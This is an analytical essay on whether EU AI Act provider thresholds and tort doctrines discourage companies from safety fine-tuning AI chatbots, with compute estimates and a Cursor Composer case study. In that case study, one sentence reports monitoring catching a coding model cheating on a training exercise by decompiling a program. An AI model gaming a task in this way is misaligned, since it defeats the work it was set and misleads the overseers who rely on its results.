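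The compute thresholds have also changed. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* describes a version of the guidelines in which a modified model counted as new if the modification used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Even the lower fallback figure in the final guidelines is about ten times higher. This change favoured modifiers, but according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission expects the threshold to cover more of them in future. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* adds that a model trained with less compute than the indicative minimum can still count as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well. A firm that expects to sell its chatbot for years therefore cannot treat any of these figures as a permanent safe harbour.

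Legal scholars can further raise a firm's estimate of its chance of becoming a provider. Hacker and Holweg suggest that institutions may want to "err on the side of caution" and assume that significant fine-tuning makes them providers. They also think reinforcement learning usually counts as substantial. A firm that followed their advice and treated this view as settled law would put its chance close to 100% when training its chatbot on clinicians' preferences.

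Williams and colleagues propose a rule that could have a similar effect. It would impose duties on a modifier that knowingly altered the safeguards of a regulated model "in a significant way". They explain that they mean a company that circumvents or disables protections. But a firm that teaches a model to recognise suicidal users also alters its safeguards, quite possibly in a significant way. If a legislature copied the wording without the explanation, the rule would apply to safety fine-tuning but not to much of the training that only adds skills.

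Schnurr notes that planned changes to a high-risk system need no new assessment, so providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the initial assessment. But *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) observes that a planned change describes a future version of the system before it exists. Such a description is fairly easy to write for routine retraining on more data of the same kind. It is harder to write for a failure nobody foresaw, such as a chatbot not recognizing that users who are giving away their belongings may be in crisis. A broad plan for retraining on crisis conversations might cover that failure, but the firm could not be sure, and training that corrects an unexpected danger may be the most valuable kind.

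### Duties passed down by contract

A modifier that stays below the one-third threshold may still face duties, because the base-model developer can write them into a contract. If the original provider remains responsible for smaller modifications, as Orrick believes, it has to keep its documentation up to date, but the Act does not require modifiers to tell it what they have changed. Orrick therefore recommends that base-model developers impose terms on their licensees, including

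- prompt reports of any modification or fine-tuning
- a right to audit the licensee
- documentation detailed enough to meet the developer's own duties under the Act
- payment of the cost of updating regulatory disclosures
- compensation if the developer is fined because of the licensee's breach
- limits on the kind of fine-tuning the licensee may do.

In the decision model, the cost of these terms belongs with c rather than K, because a firm that trains is certain to pay it. With the invented figures, the firm could absorb up to €100,000 of these costs if its share of the damages stayed at one half. If its share rose to 0.9, it could absorb only €20,000, and an audit and a lawyer's review of the contract might cost that much.

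Orrick's list is advice to developers, so it does not show how many of them use such terms. But Williams and colleagues report that many already monitor how customers use their models, limit the rate of fine-tuning, and forbid attempts to get around safety features. Developers have good reason to do this, since fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, but the same measures could obstruct a firm trying to add safeguards. Crisis training requires many conversations about suicide, and a fine-tuning service that automatically screens customers' data for self-harm might reject them. Williams and colleagues expect restrictions to tighten if the law makes base-model developers responsible for what modifiers do, and they warn that some developers might prohibit modification altogether.

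Developers can pass on costs through their prices too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to several downstream companies and becomes liable for accidents. The liability directly raises investment in safety but indirectly lowers it, and the kind of safety costs determines which effect is stronger. In one case, the developer recovers its liability through higher access fees, and investment in safety does not change. A surcharge or an audit only for customers who fine-tune would favour wrappers, but these access fees would not by themselves, because every customer pays them.

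A small firm has little power to negotiate such terms with a large developer. The Act encourages the Commission's AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for contracts between suppliers and providers of high-risk systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes model clauses for public purchasers of AI, drafted with the Commission's support, as an emerging framework that could make these negotiations less unequal.

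The wellbeing firm can avoid most of these contract terms because it downloaded an open model. A developer qualifies for the Act's open-source exemptions only if it lets users modify the model freely. Orrick warns that a developer that adds restrictions could lose those exemptions, although the Commission allows reasonable terms aimed at preventing serious risks. Contracts are therefore more likely to discourage safety training on closed models.

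### What firms and their advisers report

Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) give the clearest statement from practitioners in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guest article by compliance professionals who run or advise businesses that use AI. They write that businesses "typically seek to avoid" taking on a provider's responsibilities because of the added cost and work. They also say that the vague definition of substantial modification leaves organisations uncertain.

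One of their examples looks like the behaviour the deterrence argument predicts. Unique AI, a Swiss company, sells banks and insurers a platform for building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. It adapts other companies' models with chains of prompts, retrieval and a tool that turns requests into database queries, without altering the models themselves, and it excludes high-risk uses. After obtaining a legal opinion, it concluded that for most clients it was a distributor rather than a provider, partly because it had not altered the models or trained on its clients' data.

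The article does not say that Unique AI chose this design to avoid the Act's duties. A company that handles banks' confidential documents has other reasons not to train on them, and prompts and retrieval are often cheaper. The example shows that leaving a model unaltered can help a company argue that it is not a provider, but it is not evidence that the company would otherwise have done safety training.

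Another example suggests the opposite. An IT company built chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4 with prompts and retrieval, and was unsure whether this made it the provider of a general-purpose model. It decided it was not but kept technical documentation as a precaution. Endal and colleagues use "conservative" to describe treating any adaptation as a possible trigger and documenting it. A firm could add safety training and document it in the same way.

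Schnurr comes closer to the claim about safety, urging the Commission to avoid a reading of substantial modification so broad that it "discourages providers and deployers from improving their systems". Improvements would include safety training, but Schnurr is warning about future guidance and gives no example of a firm that has held back improvements.

The law firms are more restrained. Freshfields advises clients to settle their roles by contract, and Orrick advises modifiers to keep count of their changes, but neither advises against fine-tuning. No integrator, trade body or law firm appears to have publicly reported that a company gave up safety training because of a legal threshold. Companies would have little reason to announce such a decision, so the lack of reports is weak evidence either way.

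### The weakest premise

The weakest part of the deterrence argument is its assumption that safety training brings a real chance of large new duties that a firm could avoid by building a wrapper instead. The wellbeing firm is the provider of its chatbot either way, and CMS agrees that modest fine-tuning, well below the one-third threshold, would not also give such a firm a model provider's duties.

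If the firm accepts this and puts its chance of becoming a model provider at 1%, the expected cost of the duties falls from €120,000 to €4,000, and it goes ahead with the training. The €400,000 estimate is probably also far too high, because a modifier's duties would cover only the modification. Endal and colleagues report that businesses avoid provider status, but they call the duties for general-purpose models "manageable". They say these duties mostly consist of documentation and summaries that companies usually need for other purposes.

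A firm that overestimates the risk can also pay for a legal opinion to correct its estimate. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the opinion costs €20,000 and lowers the estimate from 30% to 1%. Training then costs €74,000 in all, well below the €150,000 it would save. Training would still not be worthwhile only if the firm also expected its share of the damages to rise to 0.9, since it would then save €70,000.

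The premise is more plausible for a company that buys a finished high-risk system and wants to make it safer. Suppose the wellbeing firm sold its chatbot as a treatment for depression, and a chain of clinics wanted to train it on cases it had missed. If the training counted as a substantial modification, the clinics would take on the duties of a high-risk provider instead of a deployer's fairly light ones. Even a good lawyer could not tell them that the risk of this is close to zero, because the Commission has not yet issued its guidelines. Until August 2028, however, the rules can affect only what the clinics plan.

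## How tort law treats those who volunteer to make something safer

Tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation, has long treated people who help badly more harshly than people who do nothing. If courts treat AI the same way, safety training could raise the wellbeing firm's share of the damages even while it lowers the chance of harm.

### Bystanders and rescuers

In 1998 a motorist in Minnesota, Lillian Tiegs, offered to drive a thirteen-year-old girl with a dislocated knee to hospital. Tiegs began a U-turn, apparently without checking for traffic, and an oncoming lorry hit the van and killed the girl. Waisman (2013), in *Negligence, Responsibility, and the Clumsy Samaritan*, uses the case to explain the position at common law, which English and American judges have built up case by case. The girl's family would have had no claim if Tiegs had driven past, but once Tiegs took charge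 of the girl, the law required reasonable care, and good intentions were no defence.

The rule that bystanders owe no help has exceptions. Employers must help their employees, innkeepers must help their guests, and anyone who creates a danger must help the people in it. Minnesota, Vermont and Rhode Island also require strangers to attempt easy rescues.

Courts and scholars disagree about how badly a rescue has to go before the rescuer is liable. Many judges have required proof that the victim ended up worse off than if the rescuer had never come. A rescuer can cause this by creating a new danger, increasing the existing one, or leading other people to think that help is no longer needed. The American Law Institute's Restatements of Torts, which summarise American law and which courts often adopt, impose liability more broadly when a rescuer has taken charge of someone helpless. In one of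 their examples, a driver who stops at a tavern while taking a bleeding pedestrian to hospital is liable for the harm the delay causes, even if the pedestrian would have arrived no sooner without the driver's help. Waisman found no case that went this far.

The difference would matter to a volunteer who trained a chatbot. Suppose the original model would have offered the user who is giving away the dog a breathing exercise, and the trained model does the same. The training has not made the user worse off, so under the judges' usual rule the volunteer would not be liable. But if the trained model was so absorbing that the user talked to it all evening instead of phoning a sister, the volunteer might be liable because the model kept the user from seeking other help.

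American legislatures thought the common law might discourage rescuers, especially doctors. California passed the first Good Samaritan statute in 1959, and by 1980 every state had one. A typical statute protects people from liability when they give emergency care in good faith and without payment, unless they are grossly negligent. A Minnesota court held that the state's statute protected a rescuer named Tiegs.

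Good Samaritan protection can be narrower than it sounds. In *Van Horn v. Watson* (2008), the California Supreme Court allowed a suit against Lisa Torti, who had pulled a co-worker out of a crashed car, because it read the state's statute as covering only medical care. Stodder (2009) summed up the decision in the title *Hey Good Samaritans—Get a Lawyer!*, and California amended the statute in 2009. The wellbeing firm would not qualify under a typical statute anyway, because it charges for its product and a training run months in advance is not care at the scene of an emergency.

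### Undertaking to protect someone

The common law applies the same principle outside emergencies. A person or company that takes on a task for someone else's safety must do it carefully. The second Restatement sets this out in sections 323 and 324A.

Section 323, quoted in the Kansas case *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*, covers harm to the person who receives the service. It applies if the provider should recognise that the service is necessary to protect that person from physical harm, whether or not anyone pays for it. A provider who fails to take reasonable care is liable if that failure increased the risk of harm, or if the person was harmed because they relied on the service.

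By training its chatbot to recognise a crisis, the wellbeing firm arguably undertakes to protect its users. To show increased risk, a family would have to compare the trained chatbot with the one the firm would otherwise have sold. Delaware courts, applying the similar wording of section 324A, require "a physical change to the environment or material alteration of the circumstances". If the trained chatbot misses only users the untrained one would also have missed, the training has probably changed nothing for them. But if the chatbot used to detect talk of giving away possessions, and stopped doing so after training on other warning signs, the training has made those users less safe. In most rescues, no one can observe what would have happened without the rescuer, but the firm can run the same conversation through both versions, as Hacker and Holweg propose. It would need to do this many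 times because a model's replies vary from run to run.

Reliance depends more on what the firm tells people. If it advertises that clinicians taught the chatbot to spot a crisis, a user might stop calling a helpline, or a therapist might cancel a weekly check. The user's family could then argue that the user would have had other help without the advertisement, even if the training made no reply worse. A firm can reduce this risk by describing the limits of its training honestly.

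Intending to help does not by itself make someone liable. In the Illinois Supreme Court's *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), parents had told their son that alcohol would not be allowed at a party in their home but did nothing to enforce the rule. The court held that they had not undertaken to prevent drinking. By the same reasoning, a firm that announces a plan for crisis training and then drops it may face less liability under these two sections than a firm that carries the plan out badly, although consumer law may still penalise the false promise.

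Section 324A covers a helper who provides a service to one party for the protection of someone else. This would apply to a genuine volunteer. Suppose a suicide-prevention charity trains a crisis adapter and gives it to the wellbeing firm for nothing. Under the wording quoted in the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Bjerke v. Johnson*, the charity would be liable to a user for careless work if at least one of three things was true:

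- **Increased risk.** The adapter made the chatbot miss warning signs it had caught before.
- **A duty taken over.** The firm owes its users reasonable care and had left the crisis part of that duty to the charity.
- **Reliance.** The firm trusted the adapter and removed its own filter, or a user trusted it and sought no other help.

The second of these could make a charity liable for an adapter that merely failed to help. *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964) is a precedent from insurance. The Illinois Supreme Court held an insurer liable to people injured after it carelessly performed a free safety service that it had no obligation to provide.

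A volunteer can limit this duty, however. The Kansas Court of Appeals explained in *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS* that the duty extends only as far as the undertaking, and that the harm must be physical. If the charity said that it had trained and tested the adapter only on adults writing in English, it would probably owe little duty to a teenager who wrote in Polish. It might also argue that an adapter is a product rather than a service, which would move the dispute from section 324A to product liability law.

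Neither section distinguishes training from other methods. A firm also undertakes to protect its users if it writes a system prompt about self-harm or installs a filter that shows a helpline banner. These rules could discourage a firm from doing anything about suicide, but they give it little reason to choose prompts or filters over training.

### Liability for taking part in someone else's product

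Under product liability law, a company that sells a sound component is normally not liable when another company builds it into a dangerous product. The rule exists because a maker of valves or switches sells to thousands of customers and cannot check the design of every machine they build. Section 5 of the third Restatement's volume on products liability, published in 1998, makes an exception if the supplier "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and the defect causes the harm.

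A base model resembles such a component, although American courts have not settled whether such software is a product. If the base-model developer only supplies the model, it can argue that the wellbeing firm designed the chatbot. That argument gets weaker if the developer's engineers spend a month with the firm choosing crisis examples and deciding how the model, prompt and filter should work together. Under the official comments to section 5, technical advice about a component does not by itself amount to substantial participation. But a cautious developer might still answer only questions about its model and decline to look at the firm's design, in which case the firm would lose design help from the people who know the model best.

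The firm itself gets no protection from the component rule, with or without training, because it assembles the finished product.

A company that rebuilds a finished product can become liable as its manufacturer. Someone who repairs a machine is normally liable only for careless repairs, but under section 8 of the same Restatement, a seller of a remanufactured product is liable for its defects much as if the product were new. In *Michalko v. Cooke Color & Chemical* (1982), a contractor rebuilt part of an industrial press to its owner's specifications, and the press later injured a worker. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the contractor could be strictly liable for leaving the press without safety devices, even though the owner had not asked for any.

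The chain of clinics that retrains a finished chatbot on its patients' conversations is in a similar position. If a court treats it as a rebuilder, the chain may be liable for dangers it left in place as well as those it added. This could deter it from retraining the chatbot. But a chain that is already retraining the chatbot for another purpose, such as booking appointments, is a rebuilder anyway. It has a strong reason to add crisis training, because *Michalko* exposed the contractor to liability for leaving safety features out.

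English law has reached a comparable result for groups of companies. A parent company is not normally liable for what its subsidiary does. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), David Chandler had developed asbestosis after working for a subsidiary of Cape, an asbestos company. Cape employed medical and scientific staff who dealt with health and safety across the group. The Court of Appeal held that Cape owed Chandler a duty of care, and described circumstances that can create one:

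- the two companies are in the same line of business
- the parent knows more about the relevant safety matters, or ought to
- the parent knows, or ought to know, that the subsidiary's system of work is unsafe
- the parent ought to foresee that the subsidiary or its workers will rely on the parent's knowledge.

In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers said that a copper mine had polluted their water. The UK Supreme Court allowed them to sue the mine's British parent in England. It treated the *Chandler* list as examples and asked how far the parent had taken over, supervised or advised on the running of the mine. A parent might even owe a duty because it had published reports claiming to supervise its subsidiaries, even if it did not supervise them.

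Cape was liable because it knew about the asbestos and left the workers exposed, though a lawyer could read these cases as advice to keep away from a subsidiary's safety arrangements. A base-model developer and an integrator are usually separate companies, so the cases would not apply directly. But they suggest how an English court might reason about a developer that reviewed its customers' crisis training, found it inadequate and let the product launch anyway.

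### Moderating a bulletin board

Two American defamation cases from the 1990s come closest to supporting the claim that law can punish safety work itself. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a company sued the online service CompuServe over Rumorville, a newsletter available to its subscribers. An outside firm wrote the newsletter, and CompuServe did not review it before it went online. A federal court in New York compared CompuServe to a bookshop or library, which is liable for a libel only if it knew or had reason to know of it. The court ruled for CompuServe because it neither knew nor had reason to know of the alleged libel.

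Its competitor Prodigy did more to control content. It advertised itself as a service for families, published content rules, ran software that screened messages for offensive words, and appointed "board leaders" who could delete posts. Subscribers posted about 60,000 messages a day, far more than Prodigy could read. In October 1994 an anonymous user wrote on one of its boards that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president had committed fraud in a share offering. The firm sued for $200 million. In May 1995 a New York trial court ruled that Prodigy had exercised editorial control and was therefore a publisher, as responsible for the post as a newspaper is for a letter it prints. The parties settled later that year, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

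After these two decisions, an online service could protect itself by not moderating. Congress responded within a year by passing Section 230(c) of the Communications Decency Act in February 1996. Its first part bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The second protects a service from civil liability for good-faith efforts to restrict material it considers objectionable. The committee that settled the final text wrote that one purpose of the section was to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*.

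The first part also defeats most undertaking claims. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a man posted fake profiles of a former girlfriend with nude photographs and her work contact details. Yahoo promised her it would remove them but did not. She sued under section 323 of the Restatement, arguing that Yahoo had taken on the job and done it carelessly. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred this claim because removing a profile is what a publisher does, but it let her argue that Yahoo had broken a promise.

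The EU's response was more limited. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a company that stores other people's content is not liable for illegal material unless it knows of it and fails to act quickly. Companies feared that courts would no longer see them as neutral hosts if they searched for such material. Article 7 therefore provides that a service does not lose the exemption "solely because" it investigates voluntarily, diligently and in good faith. But once a moderator finds an illegal post, the company knows about it and must remove it. An integrator that tests its chatbot would be in much the same situation, because it could no longer claim ignorance of the failures it finds.

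Neither law would give the wellbeing firm much protection. Both mainly protect companies that carry other people's words, while the firm's own product writes the chatbot's replies. Section 230(c)(2) might protect the firm when a filter blocks a reply, but only against claims about the blocking, and a bereaved family would claim that nothing intervened.

*Stratton Oakmont* shows that a court can make a company liable because it tried to be careful, and that a legislature can quickly reverse such a ruling. The case does not support the claim that liability pushes firms from training to wrappers, because Prodigy's written rules and word filter were much like a wrapper.

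### Repairs as evidence of fault

Suppose a user dies in March, and in April the firm trains its chatbot on the warning signs it missed. The family's lawyer would like to tell the jury that the firm could have done this in February. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence usually prevents the family from using the April training to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. The rule applies to measures taken after an injury that would have made the injury less likely.

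The official notes to the rule give two reasons for excluding evidence of later improvements. A company may improve a product that was already reasonably safe, so an improvement is poor evidence of fault. Companies might also put off improvements if juries could hold the changes against them. The rule originally mentioned only negligence and other culpable conduct, and federal courts disagreed about whether it applied to strict product liability, under which a seller can be liable without being at fault (McQuillan, 2022, *Limiting Limited Liability*). A 1997 amendment extended the rule to product defects. State courts have their own rules. Around that time, sixteen of the states that had decided the question admitted such evidence in product cases, and eight excluded it.

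The rule has gaps that matter for a product that changes often. The family can still use the April training for other purposes, such as proving that better training was feasible if the firm denies it. The rule also does not cover anything done before the injury, according to a committee comment on Minnesota's version from the state's Revisor of Statutes. If the firm had trained its chatbot in February because tests showed it missing suicidal users, the family could use that training to show that the firm knew of the problem. The rule generally does not exclude reviews after an accident either, according to the legal treatise chapter *"Remedial Measures" Defined*. The jury could therefore see the firm's report on why the chatbot failed, even though it could not hear about the retraining that resulted.

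Federal courts also disagree about whether to exclude evidence of improvements that have nothing to do with the injury. In *Chlopek v. Federal Insurance* (2007), the maker of a cooling device for use after surgery had changed its warning label. The appeals court excluded evidence of the new label and considered the maker's motive irrelevant. In *In re Davol* (2021), a case about hernia mesh, a trial court required a causal link between the injury and the later measure, because the rule of exclusion would otherwise have "no logical limit". McQuillan prefers the *Davol* reading.

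A chatbot company may retrain its model every few weeks without knowing that anyone has been hurt. That routine work would be protected under *Chlopek* but might not be under *Davol*. *Who Knew?* (Vacca, 2007) notes that admitting evidence of such measures may do less to deter them, because a company that had not heard of the injury was not worrying about that lawsuit. An Arizona court disagreed in 2010, observing that a company may still fear claims from people it does not yet know about (quoted in *Rationale*, another part of the same treatise).

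Rule 407 applies in the same way to a new filter and to new training. The EU's Product Liability Directive has a loosely similar rule that a product is not defective merely because a better version or an update appears later.

### Whether fear of liability stops people from helping

All these rules rest on the belief that people who fear being sued will help less. Surprisingly little evidence supports it.

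*Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers* (1978), by William Landes and Richard Posner, analyses the economics of rescue. Much of its argument concerns the opposite rule, a duty to rescue. If the law punished strong swimmers for failing to save people, some would choose beaches where nobody was likely to drown, leaving fewer rescuers where they were needed. This suggests that strict duties to protect suicidal users might drive careful AI companies out of mental health. The argument assumes, however, that rescuers and victims are different groups. A swimmer who might also need saving would have a reason to prefer a beach where others had to help. According to Waisman, Landes and Posner found Good Samaritan statutes "puzzling from an economic standpoint" and attributed them to the political influence of doctors.

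In a 1963 American Medical Association survey, about half of doctors said fear of a claim made them unwilling to give emergency care to a stranger away from their practice. The share was 50.0% in states with a Good Samaritan statute and 50.5% in states without one. Yet no reported decision before 1959 had held a doctor liable for negligent emergency care given free. LSU Law's *Good Samaritan Laws* calls the danger a myth and explains that the lawsuits over bad emergency care involved doctors who already had a duty to treat the patient.

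The survey supports one part of the deterrence argument. People can fear a legal risk that rarely materialises, and a statute meant to reassure them may not do so. The survey also found the least fear, 45.4%, in states where nobody had proposed a statute, and the most, 52.5%, in states whose legislatures had rejected one. Waisman suggests that public debate about the danger may have made it seem more real. Lawmakers may also have proposed statutes in states where doctors were already more worried.

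This does not show what the doctors would actually have done. David Hyman, a law professor, spent more than four years collecting records of rescues from newspapers, the Carnegie Hero Fund, the American Red Cross and about twenty other organisations that give awards for bravery. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Ordinary heroes abound, expansive study of U.S. rescues shows* reports the results, which Hyman published in 2006. He found an average of 263 rescues a year in which people risked their own safety, 1,003 in which they did not, and 1.7 cases of people who failed to help. About 100 people a year died trying to save someone else.

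Award records and news stories do not give a true rate, since they miss most ordinary help and probably most ordinary failures too. But that bias can hardly explain a ratio of about 740 to 1, and the people who died accepted a risk much worse than a lawsuit. Lawsuits also seem rare. Waisman found only 108 published cases applying Good Samaritan statutes in about half a century, and the statute protected the rescuer in 57 of them. The count leaves out cases that settled.

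Hyman's evidence about rescuers is a weaker guide to how companies behave than to how individuals do. Someone who sees a child in a river acts within seconds and is unlikely to think about tort law. A company decides on safety training over several weeks, often with a lawyer's advice, and can calculate what it might owe. If fear of liability affects anyone's willingness to help, it should affect companies more than passers-by.

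Rule 407 does concern companies, but the evidence on it is no better. Harvard's *The Exploding Pinto*, a set of course materials, points out that no data test whether admitting evidence of repairs deters anyone from making them, and that most people may not know the rule exists. *Rationale* raises a practical objection. After an accident, a lawyer would tell the owner to make the repair, because the first accident would be evidence in any later case that the owner knew of the danger. Similarly, a chatbot company that left a known failure unfixed to avoid looking at fault in one lawsuit would weaken its defense in the next.

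*How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters* (Chao and Santos, 2019) reports experiments in which mock jurors considered an accident on a staircase or one involving a snowboard. Only some of the jurors, who numbered nearly 1,000 according to JD Supra's *If It Ain't Broke, and You Fix It, Take Care*, learned that the defendant had later fixed the problem. This evidence could help the plaintiff prove liability, but it could also lower the damages. The Civil Jury Project's *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* therefore suggests that a defendant who is bound to lose on liability may want to tell the jury about the repair. A company that expects this effect on damages has somewhat less to fear from improving its product.

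### Why an integrator is not a bystander

Tiegs could have driven on and owed nothing, but the wellbeing firm owes its users reasonable care before it trains anything, because it sells a product for profit to people who are stressed or lonely. It resembles the doctors in the LSU account, who were treating their own patients. A court may find the firm negligent if it does nothing about suicidal users.

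The figures used earlier for the firm's decision make the difference plain. Training cuts the chance of a death, and of €5 million in damages, from 10% to 4%. A bystander who stays away pays nothing. If the same person steps in and becomes responsible for half the damages, the expected cost is €100,000 (4% × 0.5 × €5 million), so by this measure it never pays to help. The wellbeing firm already expects to pay €250,000. Training lowers its expected damages as long as its share does not grow faster than the risk falls:

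s′/s < p/p′

Here p/p′ is 10% divided by 4%, or 2.5. The firm's share starts at one half, so it can at most double. Even in the worst case, training would reduce the firm's expected damages from €250,000 to €200,000. That €50,000 saving would only just cover the cost of the training, so a pessimistic firm might still decide against it.

Other integrators are closer to being bystanders. A business owes its customers a duty of care, but that duty does not cover every danger in their lives. In *Cunningham*, the Kansas courts held that a business had no duty to warn customers about severe weather they might meet on the way home, or to shelter them from it. Similarly, some pupils will tell a homework chatbot that they want to die. If the chatbot did not cause or worsen their distress, a court might decide that the company selling it had little responsibility for their distress. But if the company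 trains the chatbot to respond to such crises, it has arguably undertaken to protect those pupils.

Suppose, with invented shares, that the company would bear 10% of the damages before training and 50% afterwards. Its expected damages would rise from €50,000 to €100,000, because its share grows fivefold while the risk falls only by a factor of 2.5. The company therefore has a reason not to train, even though training would prevent €300,000 of expected harm. A wrapper such as a crisis prompt or a helpline banner would create the same problem, so tort law makes it attractive to add neither training nor a wrapper.

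## The case that the thresholds are too high to matter

Provider duties can discourage a firm from safety training only if the firm thinks the training could trigger them. The European Commission reserves provider status for "exceptional circumstances" and predicts in its *General FAQ* that the vast majority of developers will be able to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) adds that few modifications may currently meet the one-third test, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

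A rough count supports this. A modified model that crosses the threshold has used all of the base model's compute and at least a third more. Even if the base model took only 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicative minimum for a general-purpose model, the modified one took over 1.3 × 10^23, so it belongs on any complete list of models above 10^23. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified 201 such models, and another 126 that might qualify. By comparison, Hugging Face held over 900,000 models by 2025. Epoch AI probably missed some, but its count also includes models that companies trained from scratch, so few firms can have modified a model enough to cross the threshold.

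### How far safety training falls below the threshold

For large language models of the ordinary kind, the guidelines accept a simple estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The 6 is the sum of two steps for each token. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

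Suppose the wellbeing firm's base model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That training took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the firm fine-tunes the model on 50,000 crisis conversations of 1,000 tokens each for three passes, it trains on 150 million tokens and uses 6.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/33,000 of the threshold.

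The one-third test compares only the amounts of text that the firm and the developer train on, because both train the same model and the number of parameters cancels out. To reach the threshold, the firm would need 5 trillion tokens, or 5 billion conversations. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to avoid discouraging firms from modifying small models. The most lightly trained language model in the guidelines' worked examples has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. A third of that is still about 7,000 times as much text as the crisis training uses.

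One of the guidelines' examples uses the H100, a common Nvidia training chip, and assumes that it runs at half its peak speed. At that speed, the crisis training takes about 35 chip-hours, or an afternoon on eight chips. Reaching the threshold on the same eight chips would take almost 17 years. At an invented but plausible rental price of €2.50 per chip-hour, the firm would spend less than €100 on computing, compared with about €3 million for a modifier at the threshold.

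Reinforcement learning uses far more compute, because the model has to generate answers before it can be trained on them. A heavy run might use a million prompts, with 16 answers to each and 8,000 tokens per answer, for a total of 128 billion tokens. Each token takes about eight operations per parameter, two for generation and six for training. The run therefore uses about 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, still 29 times below the threshold. A wellbeing chatbot is unlikely to need this much, since 8,000 tokens is longer than most magazine articles.

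| Training on the 70-billion-parameter base model | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Against the one-third threshold (2.1 × 10^24) | Against the lower fallback (3.3 × 10^22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis conversations, three passes | 150 million | 6.3 × 10^19 | 33,000 times below | 530 times below |
| Heavy reinforcement learning | 128 billion | 7.2 × 10^22 | 29 times below | About twice as high |
| Enough ordinary training to reach the threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | Equal | 63 times as high |

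The last column uses the fixed figure that applies when a modifier cannot find out or estimate the base model's compute. This figure doesn't change the result for the crisis training, but it greatly changes the result for the heavy run.

These figures also weaken the argument that a firm near the threshold would cut safety training first. The crisis training uses 0.003% of what the threshold allows, so cutting it would free almost no room for other training. Even the heavy run would use only 3.4%.

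### A modifier that did cross

At least one company seems to have crossed the threshold by a wide margin. Cursor, a programming tool since renamed Grok Build, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base model. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times the base model's compute, or nine times the one-third threshold. Moonshot also mentioned Cursor's "high-compute RL training" in a public message of congratulation, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

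Cursor's additional training made up a larger share of compute in the next version, Composer 2.5. The company's *Composer* page puts that share at 85%, which is 5.7 times the base model's share and 17 times the threshold.

Cursor has not explained how it counted compute, and the Commission's rules leave out some kinds, such as exploratory experiments. But the rules would have to exclude almost 90% of the compute Cursor used on Composer 2 to bring it under the threshold. The model's abilities also changed markedly. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 and 61.3 for Composer 2 on the company's own benchmark of programming tasks, and 47.3 and 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark.

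Cursor would find it hard to argue that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model, because it also searches the web, writes plans and answers questions. In support, Cursor could cite the report's description of the model as "specializing entirely on coding ability". The Commission allows that, in exceptional cases, a model above its compute minimum may not be general enough to count.

The heavier duties for systemic risk may apply too, because Composer 2.5 is quite likely above the 10^25 threshold at which the Act presumes such risk. The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which under the guidelines includes the compute used to train any weights the company started from. If 15% of Composer 2.5's total came from Kimi K2.5, the total passes 10^25 as long as the base model took at least 1.5 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 uses only 32 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for each token. With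 those 32 billion as P, training on about 8 trillion tokens would take that much compute, and several of the much smaller models in the guidelines' examples were trained on more tokens than that.

Safety training does not seem to have pushed Cursor over the threshold. The technical report describes further pretraining on mostly code, then reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Cursor also rewarded good coding style and clear communication, and penalised habits such as leaving to-do lists unfinished. For the later model, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes harder tasks, 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and more work on communication. Its closest reference to safety is an account of Cursor's monitoring tools catching the model cheating on an exercise, where it decompiled a program to reconstruct code it was supposed to work out itself. Cursor has not disclosed its training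 data for Composer 2.5, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes, so the data may include some safety examples. But safety training on the scale of the wellbeing firm's would be a negligible part of the total.

A company in this position has little reason to avoid safety training. It already crossed the threshold by training its model to be better at programming, and a few thousand examples of safe behaviour would add only a little to its documentation. Cursor also doesn't look like a small integrator. Its technical report lists more than 50 contributors and describes a training run spread over data centres in several regions. It is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, which will make it a base-model developer.

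### Why most integrators leave the model alone anyway

Even without a threshold, many integrators would not fine-tune. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) includes case studies of 20 AI agents in actual use. Fourteen used existing models without further training. Five used supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), and one, an agent for scientific discovery, used reinforcement learning.

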